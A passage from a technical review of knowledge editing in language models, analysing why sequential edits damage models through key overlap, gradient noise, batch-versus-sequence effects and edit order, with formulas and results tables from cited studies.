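Between 200 and 500 MEMIT edits, the noise grew about 1,550-fold, while average triggering rose by only half. Stronger triggering and the larger number of terms in the sum would together account for a factor of about 14. Most of the rest probably came from output changes that had become longer or more alike, although a few very large triggering values could also have contributed without raising the average much. Longer output changes would fit the growth in target values that Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured. Damage may have partly caused the later rise in triggering, since the keys for this layer first pass through four other edited layers.

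As the noise rose, edit success declined slowly, then fell sharply past a certain level. Such a threshold is expected because an edit counted as successful if the new answer was the model's top choice, so growing noise doesn't change an edit's score until another answer outranks the new one.

#### Keeping output changes apart

AlphaEdit triggered far fewer unrelated updates than MEMIT, but its edit success still declined over a long sequence of edits. Cao and colleagues therefore focused on the output changes. Their editor, DeltaEdit, calculates β as AlphaEdit does but restricts the search for α.

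Before each edit, DeltaEdit measures how strongly the new key triggers the sum of all earlier updates. If the result is unusually high compared with a running average, DeltaEdit finds the output directions that earlier updates have used and removes them from α after every step of the search. It removes at most three-quarters of the available directions, to leave room for the new edit.

After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top choice for 93.9 percent of edits with DeltaEdit and 77.1 percent with AlphaEdit. The locality score was also higher with DeltaEdit, at 34.2 percent versus 17.6 percent. (The paper's text gives a 43.5 percent gain in edit success, which doesn't match these scores.) On ZsRE, edit success was nearly the same for both editors, at 94.9 and 94.5 percent. Cao and colleagues suggest that ZsRE answers resemble each other less, so their output changes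 overlap less to begin with.

These results are good evidence that similar output changes cause part of the damage, because both editors use the same triggering rule. But perpendicular output changes can't bring the noise to zero, because the terms with i = j remain and none of them can be negative. The noise also doesn't fully explain edit success. On GPT-2 XL, DeltaEdit reduced the noise only modestly, yet success rose from 85.9 to 93.8 percent.

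### Representation shattering

The formulas so far describe vectors inside one layer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies how an edit changes the way a model arranges a whole set of facts, using a small artificial world in which the researchers knew every fact.

The researchers placed the world's 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders, each shuffled at random. In each order, eight relations named the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It learned to recall 94 to 99 percent of them and could combine two relations it had never seen together. When the researchers projected the model's internal vectors into a few dimensions, the entities formed a ring that matched the circular order.

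To measure how far an edit distorts this arrangement, they calculated the distance between every pair of entities before and after the edit, in matrices D₀ and D:

$$R = \frac{\|D - D_0\|}{\|D_0\|}$$

A score of zero means that no distance has changed. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to make single false edits. Each edit replaced the correct entity with one that was one to four steps away from it in the same circle. The changes in recall below are in percentage points, for the edited order and for an order that had no part in the edit:

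| Distance of the edit | Recall, edited order | Recall, uninvolved order | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 | −67.0 | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 | −76.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | −77.9 | −77.9 | 27.9 |

The edits harmed the uninvolved order as much as the edited one, although the two circles share only their entities. Correct edits also did harm. When the researchers used ROME to fix facts the model had learned wrongly, average recall fell by about 22 points in all three orders. Across these edits, the distortion score accounted for 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

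Nishi and colleagues call this effect representation shattering. They hypothesise that editing breaks the shared structure a model uses to infer related facts, and that the break is worse when the new fact lies further from the old one. The results fit this hypothesis well, but R also rises when all the distances grow by the same factor, which would leave the ring intact. If the scores are plain ratios, as the formula implies, an R of 21.9 means the distances grew more than twentyfold overall, so some of the measured shattering may be the ring getting larger without breaking.

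ROME calculates its key from the entity, not the new answer, so p is the same whether the new answer is one step away or four. Only the written change, δ, differs. A larger factual change can therefore do far more damage even when the overlap between keys is the same.

A model that packs 2,048 entities into vectors of 24 numbers is much more crowded than a real one, and a single edit rarely ruins a large model. Nishi and colleagues therefore tested the same idea on the months of the year, which also form a ring inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements into the model in batches of four, such as that the month eight months after January is August. As the false answers went from one to three months off, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a revised version of MMLU gradually fell. The set contained three edits for each month, so edits with the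 same key needed different values. That conflict was present at every distance, so it can't explain the trend, but it may have added to the damage.

### Several edits to one subject

Edits to the same subject overlap the most because locate-then-edit methods take the key from the subject. Dong and colleagues showed that such edits interfere with each other inside a MEMIT batch. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) later tested them in sequence as well, in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. CounterFact averages 1.1 records per subject, so they built a dataset that averages 4.9 records per subject.

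A first test used MEMIT to make the same total number of sequential edits to GPT-J with one, two or three edits per subject. Edit success and paraphrase success fell as the number per subject rose, but the neighbourhood score and perplexity didn't change, so the edits overwrote each other without doing extra damage to the rest of the model.

Duan and colleagues then compared sequences in which the first and last edits had the same subject or different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit shared its subject. When two edits had the same subject, the cosine similarity between their keys was close to 1, and the first edit was retained far less often than in pairs with different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET all had this weakness. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN were barely affected by shared subjects, but they were generally less effective at editing.

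Dong and colleagues varied the overlap more directly, by rewording the prompts. With prompts like "John Smith's father is", all the edits to John Smith have the same key. With "The name of the father of John Smith is", the text before the subject varies with the relation, so the keys differ. The average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was 0 with the first wording, about 10 with the second and about 26 for edits to different people. Edit success in MEMIT batches rose with this distance. This is some of the clearest evidence that overlapping keys cause edits to fail, since the first two groups contain the same facts about the same person.

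This evidence also concerns only a narrow kind of failure, in which near-identical keys destroy edits that share a subject. Collapse also affects facts and abilities that don't involve the edited subjects.

### Similar facts in one batch

Facts about different subjects can still resemble each other. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write batches of 100 edits into Llama-3-8B. Edit success was 86 percent for random ZsRE facts. For facts that all stated the capital of a country, it was 71 percent in French, 64 percent in Chinese and 56 percent in a batch that mixed the two languages. AlphaEdit showed a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to entanglement, in which facts with the same concept and sentence pattern occupy overlapping regions of the model's internal space.

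The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entanglement, because the two groups contain different facts. Statements about capitals in French or Chinese may be harder to edit. Writing each statement into its own fresh copy of the model would show how much of the drop comes from batching them.

ORE, a remedy for this interference, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that adjusts the hidden states. It uses 2,000 unrelated examples to estimate the directions shared by sentences of the same pattern, then removes the four strongest from each edit's target. ORE reached 92 percent on the statements about capitals. However, without the step that keeps edits away from the shared directions, its success on 1,000 ZsRE edits fell only from 95.5 to 93.3 percent, so most of its success on ordinary facts must come from other parts of the method.

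### The same keys in a batch and in a sequence

Overlap between keys can't by itself explain why sequential edits do more damage than batched edits. A thousand facts have the same keys on the original model whether an operator writes them together or one at a time. Yet MEMIT can write thousands of edits to a model in one batch, while applying edits in sequence can destroy the same model.

Batched and sequential editing differ partly because solving for a batch jointly compensates for overlaps between its edits, while applying the same edits one at a time without accounting for earlier ones leaves those overlaps uncorrected. If the keys and targets are fixed, a sequential update rule equivalent to the joint solution removes the difference entirely.

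Yu and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B fit this account. On ZsRE, MEMIT's edit success was 87.1 percent for a batch of 2,000 edits and 34.6 percent in their sequential test. AlphaEdit, which keeps the keys of earlier edits, scored 87.4 percent in the batch and 94.5 percent in sequence. The two tests may differ in the number of edits, so the size of MEMIT's drop is uncertain, but sequential edits can clearly succeed even when facts overlap.

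In an ordinary sequence, the written change δ can also grow from one edit to the next, so the same p can produce a larger disturbance. When an editor changes several layers, the keys change too.

#### Long sequences without a record of earlier keys

Some editors keep working through very long sequences of edits without storing earlier keys. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied several of these, including RLEdit and UltraEdit, in *More Edits, More Stable*. For each edit, these methods take the gradient of the loss at the edited layer's output, subtract a running average over all edits so far, and divide by a running standard deviation. They then solve for an update that fits the current batch, with a penalty on large weight changes. The researchers' own version, StableEdit, also removes correlations between the gradient's components and starts with some practice edits to set the running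 averages.

After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100, StableEdit had an edit success of 90.6 percent and a locality score of 48.2 percent, above the unedited model's 38.9 percent. MEMIT had an edit success of 0.1 percent and a locality score of 1.4 percent. With StableEdit, the model's scores on five GLUE tasks stayed close to those of the unedited model through 30,000 edits.

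This normalisation acts on the changes that the edits write rather than separating the keys. Subtracting the average removes the component that the edits share, which would otherwise add up in one direction. In GPT-J, the cosine between successive updates stayed close to zero. The researchers also proved that, for unrelated edits, updates become perpendicular on average as the sequence continues, if the gradients' statistics change more and more slowly.

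Without normalisation, StableEdit left Mistral-7B's scores within 0.1 points of the unedited model's. The edits had failed to take effect and the model was unharmed, although Ma, Chen and colleagues describe the result as a dramatic collapse. The test shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to write anything, not that normalisation prevents damage. Their long runs are stronger evidence, because they show that a model can absorb thousands of edits with overlapping keys if the updates stay small and don't all push in the same direction.

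*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, early edits changed varied sets of weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set. Most of these later updates pointed in similar directions, so they accumulated instead of cancelling out.

### How fundamental is superposition?

Hu and colleagues' claim is correct in one sense. In a single edited layer with fixed keys, if every overlap p were zero, no edit could disturb any other fact, regardless of the order or number of edits. This kind of interference therefore requires some overlap.

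Overlap isn't a sufficient explanation, though. A "fundamental reason" for failure should explain when models fail, and overlap is present both when a batch succeeds and when a sequence fails. In the DeltaEdit, StableEdit and artificial-world experiments, the size and direction of the written changes made a large difference even though the facts' original keys stayed the same. Hu and colleagues tested damage only by applying ROME repeatedly to GPT-J and measuring the decline in its confidence in unrelated facts. They didn't check whether the model forgot the facts with the highest p first, which would have tested the explanation much more directly.

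Keys can overlap without superposition. If a layer had a separate dimension for every feature, including one for "Russian" and one for "writer", the keys for two Russian writers would still overlap because both would use those dimensions. Some of the overlap between related facts probably reflects what they have in common and would remain in a model with unlimited space. This overlap can be useful, since it helps a model generalize from one fact to similar ones.

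#### Larger models

Hu and colleagues suggest editing larger models, in which they found weaker overlap. But they didn't compare the damage across model sizes, and other results give little support to the idea that larger models suffer less. In Li and colleagues' ROME tests, a larger Pythia model fared worse than a smaller one. After Cao and colleagues ran a sequence of 3,000 MEMIT edits on each model, 25.7 percent of the edits still worked on GPT-2 XL, but none did on Llama-3-8B, which is about five times as large. The two models also differ in design and training, and Cao and colleagues think that Llama's smaller weights make it more sensitive. A fair test would make the same edits to several sizes of one model family, tune the editor for each, and measure both p and the damage.

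## Gradient noise and fine-tuning on one edit at a time

Fine-tuning editors move the weights in many small steps along gradients, rather than solving for a new matrix. The gradient from one edit can differ greatly from the average over all the edits. This variation between examples or mini-batches is called gradient noise, and it could explain why training on one edit at a time damages a model even when training on the same facts in a larger batch does little harm.

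### Why a single edit gives a noisy gradient

Suppose four edits have gradients of 5, −3, 4 and −2 for the same weight. A mini-batch of all four uses their average, which is 1. Training on one edit at a time uses gradients up to five times as large, and two of the four have the opposite sign to the average.

More generally, let the gradient of edit i be μ + ε_i, where μ is the average over all the edits and ε_i is the part peculiar to that edit. If a mini-batch contains B edits drawn independently, then

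$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

where g_i is the gradient of edit i and σ² is the variance of a single edit's gradient. With 100 edits in the mini-batch, the typical deviation from μ is a tenth as large as with one.

Depth-first training continues on each edit until the model has learned it, so the deviations add up. When 25 steps each use a different edit, unrelated deviations partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 5 times a single deviation. If all 25 steps use the same edit, the deviation is nearly the same each time and the sum can approach 25 times a single deviation, though the actual factor is lower because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the edit.

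Breadth-first training visits every edit once per epoch. The differences between each edit's gradient and the average gradient sum to zero over the whole set, so with very small steps they cancel over an epoch, even at a batch size of 1. With larger steps they don't fully cancel, because each edit's gradient depends on weights that the previous edits have already changed.

Noise can harm unrelated abilities because pretraining leaves a model near a minimum of its loss on ordinary text. If noise moves the weights by random amounts that average zero and have covariance Σ, the loss rises on average by about

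$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where H measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Movements in opposite directions both raise the loss, so their effects don't cancel. But noise along directions where the loss is flat does no harm. The damage therefore depends on how large the noise is and on whether it falls in directions that other abilities use.

### The same edits, depth-first and breadth-first

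In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues argued that depth-first training had given fine-tuning an undeserved reputation as a poor editing method. They said that this kind of training makes later edits overwrite earlier ones and, separately, that it destabilises the model's general ability because each update is based on a single edit.

Their first experiment switched from depth-first to breadth-first training while keeping the batch size at 1. They tested several fine-tuning methods on 1,000 edits and measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks, including MMLU, arithmetic and translation. These are the ZsRE results for the two methods that could write the edits, in percent, with the depth-first score before the arrow and the breadth-first score after it:

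| Model and method | Edit success | General ability | General ability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 25.4 → 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |

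Edit success rose sharply in every row, and also on CounterFact. General ability rose in nine of the twelve comparisons across the two datasets and fell in the other three. The largest fall was on CounterFact, where Llama-3-8B edited with AdaLoRA dropped from 49.9 to 39.3 percent. With FT-M, every model's general ability was still far below its original level.

Two other methods, FT-L and RoseLoRA, wrote almost none of the edits in either pipeline. FT-L trains only on the last token of each answer, and RoseLoRA changes very few weights.

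On Llama-3-8B, FT-M does worse with depth-first than breadth-first training mostly because later edits overwrite earlier ones. In the depth-first test with five groups of 200 edits, the final success rates were 51, 71, 76, 86 and 96 percent, from the first group to the last. Each group had started with a high score, so the model had learned the early edits and then lost them. After five breadth-first epochs, all five groups scored between 97 and 99 percent.

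Both pipelines used single-edit gradients, but only breadth-first training returned to an edit after later ones had disturbed it. That difference can explain the improvement from breadth-first training without gradient noise.

### What larger mini-batches add

The second experiment kept the breadth-first pipeline and increased the batch size. This substantially improved general ability with FT-M, which overtook AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA itself gained only a little, perhaps because its low-rank updates were already restricted. (The QAEdit tests in which FT-M did best with single edits trained on each batch in turn, so they don't contradict this.)

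The two changes therefore had mostly different effects. Revisiting the edits fixed overwriting, while larger mini-batches restored much of the lost general ability. The second result is what we would expect if gradient noise had caused that loss, but Yang and colleagues inferred the noise from the improvement without measuring the variance of the gradients.

Batch size also changes the number of steps. One epoch over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 steps at a batch size of 1 but 10 at a batch size of 100. If the learning rate and number of epochs stay the same, the larger batch will usually move the weights less, whether or not the single-edit gradients were noisy. Weaker training could therefore also explain why paraphrase success fell somewhat as the batches grew. Yang and colleagues instead compared this drop with an older finding that models trained on large batches generalise less well. Comparing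 batch sizes at the same number of steps would help to decide between these explanations.

Mini-batches also don't protect a model if training changes too many weights. Using a standard fine-tuning library, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on 3,000 ZsRE edits, and then repeated the training with only one selected matrix or layer. General ability, in percent, was:

| Weights trained | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
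|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| All | 40.4 | 16.1 | 59.1 |
| Selected matrix or layer | 56.0 | 41.4 | 60.8 |

Mistral scored about as low under full fine-tuning as under FT-M with single-edit steps. Qwen was unharmed, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

Yang and colleagues used these findings to build LocFT-BF, an editor that combines breadth-first training, mini-batches and a selected location. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, edit success was 99.0 percent and general ability was almost unchanged at 57.0 percent. Paraphrase success on CounterFact was only 33.2 percent, but training each edit with random text in front of the prompt raised it to 50.9 percent without reducing general ability.

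#### A retest with a different result

*KLOD* describes a retest of LocFT-BF that found much more damage. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edit success was 99.8 percent, but general ability had fallen from 62.1 to 41.9 percent and locality was only 1.9 percent. Yang and colleagues had reported almost no loss of general ability with the same model, number of edits and edited matrix. The unedited model's scores in the two tests differ by about five points, so the set-ups weren't identical, but that difference doesn't explain a 20-point drop. On ZsRE, general ability stayed intact in the retest too.

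*KLOD* attributes the collateral damage to the training loss. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when the model already prefers it, and it doesn't control how the probabilities of the other words change. The paper's editor stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches 85 percent. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other words and in the model's predictions within the prompt.

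In the same breadth-first pipeline, these changes together raised general ability to 60.8 percent and locality to 44.8 percent. With the stopping rule alone, the scores were 44.2 and 2.0 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the penalties. This shows that mini-batches alone don't prevent the damage. The source of the damage remains unclear, because a penalty on changed outputs would oppose drift from gradient noise as well as drift from overlapping facts.

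### What the 100,000-edit result means

Yang and colleagues also increased the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000. LocFT-BF kept nearly perfect edit success and preserved general ability on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-72B, edit success was 99.8 percent, paraphrase success was 57.6 percent, and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent.

They describe this as sequential editing, but breadth-first training passes over the whole set of edits in every epoch. The mini-batches are steps within one joint training run, so in the terms used for MEMIT, the result is closer to one batch of 100,000 edits than to 100,000 updates, each made without regard to earlier edits.

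Yang and colleagues propose retraining on the full stored set of edits after each request, which turns a sequence of edits into a growing batch. This avoids overwriting because old edits stay in the training data, but each retraining takes more compute as the set grows.

LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit on Llama-3-8B in the test with 3,000 edits. At that rate, one training run over 100,000 edits would take 7.5 hours. Retraining from the original model after every request would take about 43 years in total by the 100,000th edit, while retraining after every 1,000 requests would take about 16 days. The version in the standard library took 0.04 seconds per edit, which would reduce those totals to about 6 years and a little over 2 days. Continuing from the already edited model might need fewer passes and less time. Yang and colleagues are right that retraining is practical with a buffer,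 but retraining after every request becomes very slow for a large store of edits.

The *KLOD* tests went up to 150,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF again kept general ability similar to KLOD's, but locality fell for both methods between 3,000 and 150,000 edits, from about 51 to roughly 30 percent for LocFT-BF and from over 85 to around 60 percent for KLOD. Edit success was still around 90 percent at 150,000 edits, so a larger set of edits can disturb many more unrelated facts even when most of the edits survive.

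### Lifelong normalisation

RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit process each batch once and keep running statistics of the gradients, but no record of earlier keys. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma and colleagues call this lifelong normalisation.

For each edit, the editor records the input h to the edited layer and the gradient v of the loss at the layer's output. If the new batch has n edits and the total so far is N, the running average changes from m_{t−1} to

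$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n}{N}(\bar v_t - m_{t-1})$$

where v̄_t is the average gradient in the new batch. A similar formula updates the running standard deviation, s_t. The editor then normalises each component of the gradient:

$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m_t}{s_t}$$

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the solution, turns the normalised gradients into a weight change. With the inputs as the columns of H and the rescaled gradients, with their signs reversed, as the columns of V, the update is

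$$\Delta = V H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

UltraEdit uses the normalised gradients directly, while RLEdit first passes them through a hypernetwork. StableEdit replaces the separate standard deviations with a full covariance matrix.

Lifelong normalisation removes the average gradient that a mini-batch keeps. In the example with gradients of 5, −3, 4 and −2, a mini-batch updates the weight using the average of 1 and discards the differences. Lifelong normalisation subtracts the average, which would otherwise accumulate from batch to batch, and keeps the differences of 4, −4, 3 and −3. If the parts peculiar to each edit were the main cause of damage, an editor that keeps them should do badly over long sequences, unless something else limits their size.

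#### When early edits help later ones

Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked better when they made the first half beforehand than when they skipped it. The full sequence was 20,000 edits in 200 batches for RLEdit and for UltraEdit, and 2,000 edits in 20 batches for MALMEN.

This is unusual, since early edits normally make later ones harder. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the running statistics. An editor that starts halfway must estimate the average gradient from its first batch of 100, while one that has run from the beginning already has 10,000 gradients to use. They proved that the expected error in the estimated average shrinks towards zero as edits accumulate, and that it is smaller at the start of the later edits if earlier batches came first.

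The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Gradients change smoothly with the weights and have bounded average squared size, and their covariance stays within fixed positive limits.
- The true average and covariance of the gradients change less and less from batch to batch, at a rate that falls faster than 1/t.

The third assumption is the hardest to justify. Ma and colleagues show that the weight updates stay bounded under the same assumptions if certain quantities in the regression and the inverse covariance also have finite fourth moments, which rules out very frequent extreme values. But bounded updates could still keep moving the weights, and the gradients with them, at a steady rate. To check the assumption, they measured how much the running estimates changed between batches and found that the changes shrank. This is weak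 evidence because the formula for m_t multiplies each new deviation by n/N, so its changes tend to shrink even if the true average keeps moving.

Real edit requests also aren't independent draws from one distribution, since a news event can produce many related edits at once. Ma and colleagues used StableEdit to make 20,000 edits from one dataset, then switched to 400 ZsRE edits. Its success rate on those 400 was 89.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent without the switch. The small loss is encouraging, but the distribution wasn't entirely new, because StableEdit's warm-up had used ZsRE examples.

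Ma and colleagues also tested whether early edits help by updating the statistics or by changing the weights. StableEdit normally starts with a warm-up of 2,000 practice edits. They replaced these with 100 examples that updated the statistics without changing the weights, and the final scores differed by an average of 0.5 points. This supports their explanation that the benefit comes from the statistics. But the whole benefit of the warm-up may be small, because removing it in a different test on Mistral-7B lowered edit success by only 1.9 points.

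#### How far it protects general ability

Lifelong normalisation seems to delay the loss of general ability rather than prevent it. Yang and colleagues found that general ability declined sharply with both RLEdit and UltraEdit beyond 20,000 edits, and *KLOD* also reports substantial losses with UltraEdit in long sequences. Ma and colleagues found stable GLUE scores through 30,000 edits, but this is weaker evidence because GLUE tasks are short. In their runs of up to 2 million edits, they tracked editing scores, not general benchmarks.

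Measured edit success also depends on the scoring method. Ma and colleagues checked the model's top predictions against the answer, and UltraEdit scored 90.1 percent on Llama-3-8B after 20,000 ZsRE edits. When Yang and colleagues had the model write out its answers, UltraEdit scored 34.9 percent after only 3,000 edits.

### Narrow tasks in series or mixed together

Operators also fine-tune models for whole tasks, which raises the same choice between training in turn and training on everything together. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks. The columns below follow the order of the series. Intent classification is scored by exact match, and the other tasks are scored by word overlap with a reference answer:

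| Training | Intent classification | Question answering | Summarisation | Chatbot responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 |
| Separate model for each task | 99.5 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| All tasks mixed | 97.7 | 39.8 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| In series, all weights | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| In series, LoRA | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 |

After training in series, the model scored 64 points lower on intent classification than it had before any fine-tuning, so it lost an existing ability as well as what it had learned from the first task. Some of this loss may come from a change in answer format, since a model trained to write replies may no longer produce a bare label. Laskar and colleagues found that skills carried over better between tasks with similar kinds of output.

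Gradient noise is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Mixing four tasks makes the examples more varied, so the gradients should be at least as noisy as when training on one task at a time. Yet mixed training came within two points of the separate models on every task. As with the factual edits, the important difference was that the model kept training on all the material.

The four tasks tell us little about abilities outside customer support. Other studies have measured these, although they don't all compare the two schedules:

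- *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 points. After training on nutrition, Qwen3-8B's score for acknowledging questions that weren't about food fell from 99.6 to 10.7 percent. This damage came without a series of tasks.
- *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) followed models that process images and text through five tasks in series. Scores on held-out tasks stayed almost flat when training changed only certain attention matrices or part of the feed-forward component. With other choices, the models forgot a good deal after a counting task, then partly recovered after learning to identify birds.
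- *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study in which continual fine-tuning lowered MMLU by about 10 percent, and another in which training on synthetic examples of old material reduced forgetting.

The recovery in the multimodal models shows that a low score partway through a series doesn't always reflect a permanent loss. It also makes the final score a poor guide to the worst damage during the series.

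Mixed training isn't always better for the task itself. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned a rule either directly or by first learning a broader rule and then revising it. Learning in two stages gave higher final accuracy in most of the full fine-tuning settings. However, the two rules were related, so learning the first helped with the second, and learning one fact rarely helps a model learn a separate one. The experiment also measured only performance on the trained task, so it can't show which schedule better preserves other abilities.

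### Noise or overlap?

Gradient noise can't be a general explanation for damage from sequential edits, because closed-form editors do the same kind of damage without it. Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, and scores on downstream tasks fell as edits accumulated. These editors calculate each weight change directly from keys and values, with no sampled gradient. They do use gradient descent to find the target values, one edit at a time, but MEMIT runs the same search when it makes a large batch of edits together, and the batch does far less harm.

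Liu and colleagues also found that the batch-equivalent rule outperformed the other closed-form sequential rules over long runs. All of these rules can write one edit at a time without sampling gradients, so the difference must come from how they account for earlier edits. When Anand added random changes of the same size as real edits, the model was almost unharmed. Gradient noise follows the directions of the edits, so it could do more damage than random changes, but its size alone isn't enough to cause much harm.

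Overlap between keys can't by itself explain why FT-M did much better with breadth-first than with depth-first training, because both used the same facts, which have the same keys in the original model. It can explain the difference only if breadth-first training adjusts for the overlap, as MEMIT's batch solver does, and depth-first training doesn't. This explanation accounts for the rise in edit success at a batch size of 1 better than noise does.

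Overwriting explains the effect of larger mini-batches less well, because breadth-first training had already cured it and larger mini-batches still improved general ability further. Reduced gradient noise is a plausible cause, and so is a smaller total weight change from taking fewer steps. The present evidence can't separate the two.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to test for overlap. Training on one task did more damage to a second when the two relied on more of the same components. To test whether this overlap caused the damage, the researchers froze the shared components and trained only the rest. For edits, such a test would also need a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen components, since freezing any components limits how far the weights can move.

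A test of both explanations would use two sets of facts that are equally hard to learn, one with keys that overlap strongly with those of ordinary text and one with keys that overlap weakly. Researchers would train the same matrix on each set, once with single-edit gradients and once with the average gradient over the whole set. This would vary the sampling noise, which the average gradient lacks, while keeping the learning rate and number of steps fixed. They would compare general ability at equal edit success and record the size of the total weight change, since it might still differ.

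If noise is the main cause, then for both sets the average gradient should preserve general ability and single-edit gradients should damage it. If overlap is the main cause, the strongly overlapping set should do more damage even with the average gradient, and noise should add little. The formula ½ tr(HΣ) makes a third result seem likely, in which single-edit gradients do serious extra damage only when the keys overlap strongly with those of ordinary text. The overlap would then determine how much damage results when noise moves the weights.

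## The order of the edits

Applying the same edits to the same model in a different order can produce a different model. Order doesn't affect the result of a joint batch or of a batch-equivalent sequence whose keys and targets stay fixed, but it can with most editors in ordinary use.

### Measuring an order effect

To measure an order effect, a tester restores the original weights, applies the same edits in a new order, and compares the resulting model with the first edited one. The comparison should cover how many edits still work in each model, how the models perform on facts and tasks that the edits didn't target, and how far apart the final weights are. Even ten edits have about 3.6 million possible orders, so testers usually have to sample a few at random.

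Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, proposed a simple measure for two changes, A and B:

$$\text{order sensitivity} = |\,s(A \to B) - s(B \to A)\,|$$

Here s is the model's score on a test after both changes. The sensitivity to order depends heavily on the test. When the researchers edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and also pruned a quarter of its weights, the order made no difference to the MMLU score but changed edit success by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low sensitivity can also mean that both orders failed. In one combination of fine-tuning edits with unlearning, the sensitivity was only 0.07 because almost none of the edits survived in either order.

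### Recency and path dependence

Suppose that after edit A and then edit B, a model correctly answers 40 percent of the questions about A and 90 percent of those about B, and that reversing the order swaps the scores. This is recency, in which the last edit survives best. The average is 65 percent either way, so an operator who values both edits equally has no reason to prefer one order. Path dependence in the stricter sense means that the order changes the overall result, such as the average edit success or the damage to facts that neither edit targeted.

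A test on task A alone can't separate forgetting from the effect of training order. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders. The amount of task A that a model forgot while learning task B almost equaled the difference in A's loss between the two orders. Kwapong describes this result as close to true by construction, since a model that learns A last ends near its best performance on A.

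Recency can be measured by the number of edits made between an edit and its test, which *SAKE* (2025), a benchmark for editing audio-language models, calls the gap. In *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) found strong recency in an add-on adaptor for Llama-2-7B when they made 1,000 edits in 100 batches. Nearly every batch scored 100 percent immediately after it was written, but the final average was about 60 percent, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero.

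Whether an edit survives can depend on the subjects of later edits as well as on its position. Duan and colleagues found that a first edit fared worse if the last edit had the same subject, even though the first edit was in the same position in both sequences.

Wang and Li also shuffled the same edits 100 times. The average success rate varied by more than 20 points with 1,000 edits, and from about 30 to 90 percent with 100 edits. If all edits were equally fragile, recency alone wouldn't change the average. Shuffling also changed which edits shared a batch, and the adaptor did better when the edits within a batch were similar. Grouping similar edits raised the success rate of their improved adaptor from 78 to 82 percent. That gain may come more from the contents of the batches than from their order.

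### Why reversing two steps changes the weights

The effect of order is easiest to calculate for two small gradient steps. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, H_A and H_B their matrices of second derivatives, and η the step size. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the difference between the final weights as

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

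The first step moves the weights, which changes the gradient that the second step uses. Swapping the steps would give the same result only if these changes cancelled out.

For a layer with one output and a squared-error loss, the difference is exactly

$$\eta^2\,(k_A\cdot k_B)\,(r_B k_A - r_A k_B)$$

where k_A and k_B are the keys and r_A and r_B are the residuals on the starting weights. With η = ½, this gives the gap of (0.04, −0.12) between the two orders in the two-edit example. Like the disturbance from one edit to another, the gap grows with the overlap between the keys, so related facts should usually show larger order effects than unrelated ones.

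### Removing landmarks from three small models

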